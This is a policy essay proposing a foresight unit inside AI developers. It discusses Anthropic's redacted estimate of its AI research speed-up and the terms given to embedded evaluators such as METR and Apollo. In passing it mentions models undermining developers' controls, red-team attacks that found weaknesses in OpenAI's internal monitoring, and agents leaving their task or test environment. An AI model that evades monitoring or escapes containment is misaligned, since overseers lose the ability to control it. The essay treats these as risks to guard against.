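Secrecy lets a unit write frankly about unfinished products and can keep dangerous knowledge from spreading. Anthropic removed most of the best evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a review of the company's research speed. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the missing details were commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid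 Slowdown Calls* (2026).

The same episode is also the best argument for publication. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", the level that matters for one of its policy's thresholds. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi) reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR read the evidence as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

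Anthropic's public sentence may have been its honest best guess, but it left out the uncertainty, which readers most needed to know. Publishing that uncertainty wouldn't have helped a competitor build anything. METR handled its own redactions better by listing the kinds of important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. A foresight unit could likewise keep its analysis private and publish its probabilities, or at least how many warnings it gave and how leaders responded.

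### Who works there, and for how long?

Specialists close to the work notice things that others miss, as the Franck committee's low estimate of the bomb's power suggests. But a unit staffed only by machine-learning researchers may overlook how a bank or hospital will use a model. A mixed staff is better at anticipating such uses but slower to agree. A small unit can employ a few specialists permanently and borrow others for a year. The borrowed staff then return to their teams knowing what the unit does.

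Permanent funding protects a foresight unit from the kind of quick closure that ended OpenAI's earlier units, but a fixed term gives leaders a regular chance to end a unit that has become useless. The term should be longer than the period most of the unit's forecasts cover. The head of the Government Accountability Office serves a single 15-year term. Five years would be long for an AI company, but a two-year term would end before many of the unit's first forecasts came due.

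### Embedded outside evaluators

Developers have recently tried to get independence by bringing in outsiders. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged ongoing, "employee-like" access for evaluators who would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains models. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the pledge in full. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. In January, before these pledges, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) wrote that outside evaluators often got limited access to models, limited information and little time.

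The two companies have since agreed quite different terms.

| Evaluator | Staff and time | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, ongoing | Risks, incidents and the company's practices | No customer data, privileged legal material or model architecture |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models undermine their developers' controls, and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI approves which staff they may interview |
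| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | No public results about internal-only models |
| METR at OpenAI | Not public | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run so far | One run, with a second assessment not yet settled |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Not public | What happens inside models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR's staff have desks at Anthropic, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted material. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages employees to talk to the team as they would to a colleague.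 Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons, needs approval to publish.

OpenAI's terms, announced on 16 November, fall short of Altman's promise. No assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so. None of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, as thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

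OpenAI answers that no standards for this work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The planned second phase with Transluce supports this a little, since Transluce is supposed to spend about eight weeks early in 2027 on a broader assessment that includes how test results inform release decisions. But OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information improperly in an outside safety collaboration, which makes the assurance harder to accept. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, and he now calls Altman's promise an "overpromise" that OpenAI wants to drop. Having been fired, the three aren't neutral witnesses, but their dismissal could discourage other employees from speaking freely to assessors.

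None of these evaluators can stop a release or a training run. Their main power is to publish, and each developer could end the arrangement. Gyges argues that METR is therefore no real check on Anthropic, and that it also has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies. METR has disclosed such ties, including a research centre it shares with some of the companies' employees. The lack of authority is a stronger objection than the staffing or the social ties. Money is less of a problem, since METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, according to its *Updates*.

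Even without a veto, METR has had some influence. After it reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report, the company planned changes that METR (2026) expected to appear in the public version. In October, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee finished three weeks of attacks on OpenAI's internal monitoring and reported several new weaknesses. But both projects used arrangements older than the September pledge, and McCandlish says that the study of Anthropic's research speed was also separate from it. As of early November, METR had published nothing that it labels as a product of the new access, so it is too early to judge what that access adds.

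Anthropic compares its evaluators to the government examiners who work inside large banks, though it admits the parallel is imperfect. Bank examiners have legal powers that METR lacks, but even they miss problems. In 2012, JPMorgan lost about $6 billion on derivatives while dozens of federal examiners worked in the bank.

Time on site matters too. Investigators of the Hugging Face attack had six days at OpenAI and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents with "significantly worse judgment" than human researchers, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

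Embedded evaluators mostly examine models and practices that already exist, so they don't replace a foresight unit. But they could check its work and provide the outside estimate of whether the company will keep its promises.

### A design for ten people

Suppose a developer sets up a unit with a director, two forecasters, two technical researchers, a biologist, an economist and a lawyer. Two more members join for a year, one from the release team and one from research infrastructure. The director reports to the chief executive, but only the company's independent board members can dismiss the director or cut the unit's five-year budget. The unit's staff receive cash instead of company shares.

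Each year the unit answers four questions:

- Which safeguard will take longer to build than the model that needs it?
- What could the company's agents do to outsiders if their isolation failed?
- Which harms are building up across several releases or several companies?
- Which of its own safety promises is the company most likely to break?

The chief executive may add a fifth question but can't remove any of the four. A ten-person unit has about 440 working weeks a year. It spends half of them on the questions and caps urgent requests and help with launches at 44 weeks each, so that it doesn't become another release team. It spends the rest on indicators, forecasts and exercises.

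The unit should see training plans a year ahead, test results on the day the release team gets them, and all incident records. It should be able to interview any employee without a manager's approval, which Apollo can't do at OpenAI. It doesn't need access to customer data or the models' weights, and without that access, the company loses less if one of the unit's accounts is hacked.

The foresight unit's main power is to demand a written reply from leaders. In January, leaders agree on the indicators, the levels that trigger a demand, and what happens if they don't reply.

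| Trigger | Reply due within | If leaders don't reply |
|---|---|---|
| AI research moves at 1.5 times its fastest earlier pace | 30 days | No larger training run starts |
| A safeguard is more likely than not to arrive after the model that needs it | 30 days | Training of that model doesn't start |
| The share of checked tests in which agents leave their task doubles in a quarter | 7 days | The company adds no more tests of that kind |
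| The chance of breaking a safety promise within a year passes 30% | 30 days | The forecast goes to the outside evaluators |

A reply must accept the advice, reject it or set a date for a decision, and give reasons. Leaders can reject the advice the same afternoon and carry on, because the penalties in the last column apply only if they don't reply. The unit sets the second trigger using the lead-time rule. The first trigger comes well before Anthropic's threshold of a doubling because, at 1.97 times, just short of that threshold, people were arguing over measurement when they should have been discussing what to do.

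The release team and the unit meet twice for each model. When leaders approve the training plan, the unit writes two pages on the abilities it expects the model to have, and the release team decides which of them need new tests. Before testing starts, both teams separately record forecasts of the results. A member of the unit attends the release meeting, where the unit's view goes into the minutes but the unit has no vote.

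Each year the unit makes about 60 forecasts that will resolve within 12 months, and compares each with the release team's forecast and a simple extension of the trend. Suppose the unit's average Brier score is 0.02 better than the release team's, and the difference on single questions typically varies by about 0.1. Distinguishing that lead from luck would take roughly 96 independent questions, or 19 months of forecasting at this rate. Internal auditors keep the scores and record which warnings leaders accepted and what acting on each warning would have cost.

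### Would it work?

Capture is the hardest problem to prevent through the unit's design. The staff hold no shares, but they have friends in the company and may want jobs there later. The directors who protect them may want growth as much as the chief executive does. Outside evaluators can help if the company lets them see the unit's drafts as well as its final papers, because they can then easily spot a warning that gets milder with each draft.

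Leaders could also ignore the unit by answering every warning with the same paragraph. The design can't prevent this, but it leaves a record that the board, a court or a later chief executive could read. If this continues for two years, the directors should either turn the most important triggers into binding rules for the release team to enforce or close the unit.

A foresight unit may turn out to be redundant. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework already included a workstream for "unknown unknowns", meaning risks that none of its categories covered. A good safety team could answer the four questions itself if someone protected its time. Comparing the paired forecasts would test this. If, after 19 months, the release team predicts its own models as well as the unit does, and has started early enough on safeguards that take a long time to build, the company doesn't need a separate ten-person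 unit.

Waiting 30 days for leaders to write a reply is too slow for some risks. A capability that doubles every four months grows by about 19% in that time. This delay is tolerable for a safeguard that takes a year to build, provided the trigger allows for the extra month. It is far too long when an agent has just left its test environment. The engineer on duty then has to stop the run without asking anyone, and the unit's contribution would have been to get that authority agreed months earlier.
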